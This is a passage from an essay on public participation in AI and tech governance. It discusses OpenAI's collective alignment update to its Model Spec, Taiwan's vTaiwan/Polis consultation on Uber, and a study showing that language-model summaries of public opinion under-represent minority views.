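LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted it to allow political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined because people could use it for large-scale manipulation. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI put that off until it had done more research.

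OpenAI had a reasonable argument about political content, since people who judged one answer at a time had no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent out a million of them. But the company still decided which changes to make. It adopted a clarification that fitted its existing principles and held back on changes that didn't, and it warned that public input was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the document. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms that it says help "keep humanity in control".

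### Making disagreement costly to ignore

A large public process can matter even if nobody has to follow its results. It shows where people disagree and which compromises they would accept, and officials who ignore a published result may have to explain why. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so outsiders can check how the company interpreted them.

The best-known case comes from Taiwan, where students occupied parliament in 2014 over a trade agreement. The government afterwards asked civic-minded programmers to help it consult the public. They set up a process called vTaiwan, which in 2015 took up the dispute over Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Taxi drivers wanted the government to stop them, which many passengers opposed.

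On Polis, people could agree or disagree with a statement or write a new one, but they couldn't reply to each other. At first the software found one group that supported Uber and another that opposed it. Statements became more prominent when both groups supported them, so people began to write ones their opponents could accept, for example that passengers needed proper insurance or that taxis should offer service as good as Uber's.

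Officials then held a public meeting with Uber and the taxi associations to discuss the points of agreement. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi. These taxis didn't have to be yellow and passengers could book them by app, but their drivers needed a professional licence. Uber left Taiwan in February 2017 after the government raised its fines, and returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental companies.

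The participants probably affected these rules, because the government had no agreed plan when it asked them and the new rules followed several of their points. We can't be sure, since Taiwan's taxi drivers were well organized and might have won a licence requirement anyway. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that vTaiwan had considered 26 issues, about 80% of which had led to some government action. That is a much better record than Facebook's votes, although the government chose which issues to send to vTaiwan and was never bound by the answers.

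Taiwan's participants, like Facebook's voters, were a tiny share of the population. But Taiwan's participants could write the proposals, and the government wanted a settlement both sides would accept, whereas Facebook's voters could only accept or reject a document the company already wanted.

The method of summarizing comments matters too, because officials can't read thousands of them. Polis kept people's statements in their own words and showed the minority as a distinct group. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected opinions from 300 people on each of ten questions and had language models summarize them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views. An official who read only those summaries would see less disagreement than there was, and would find that disagreement easier to ignore.
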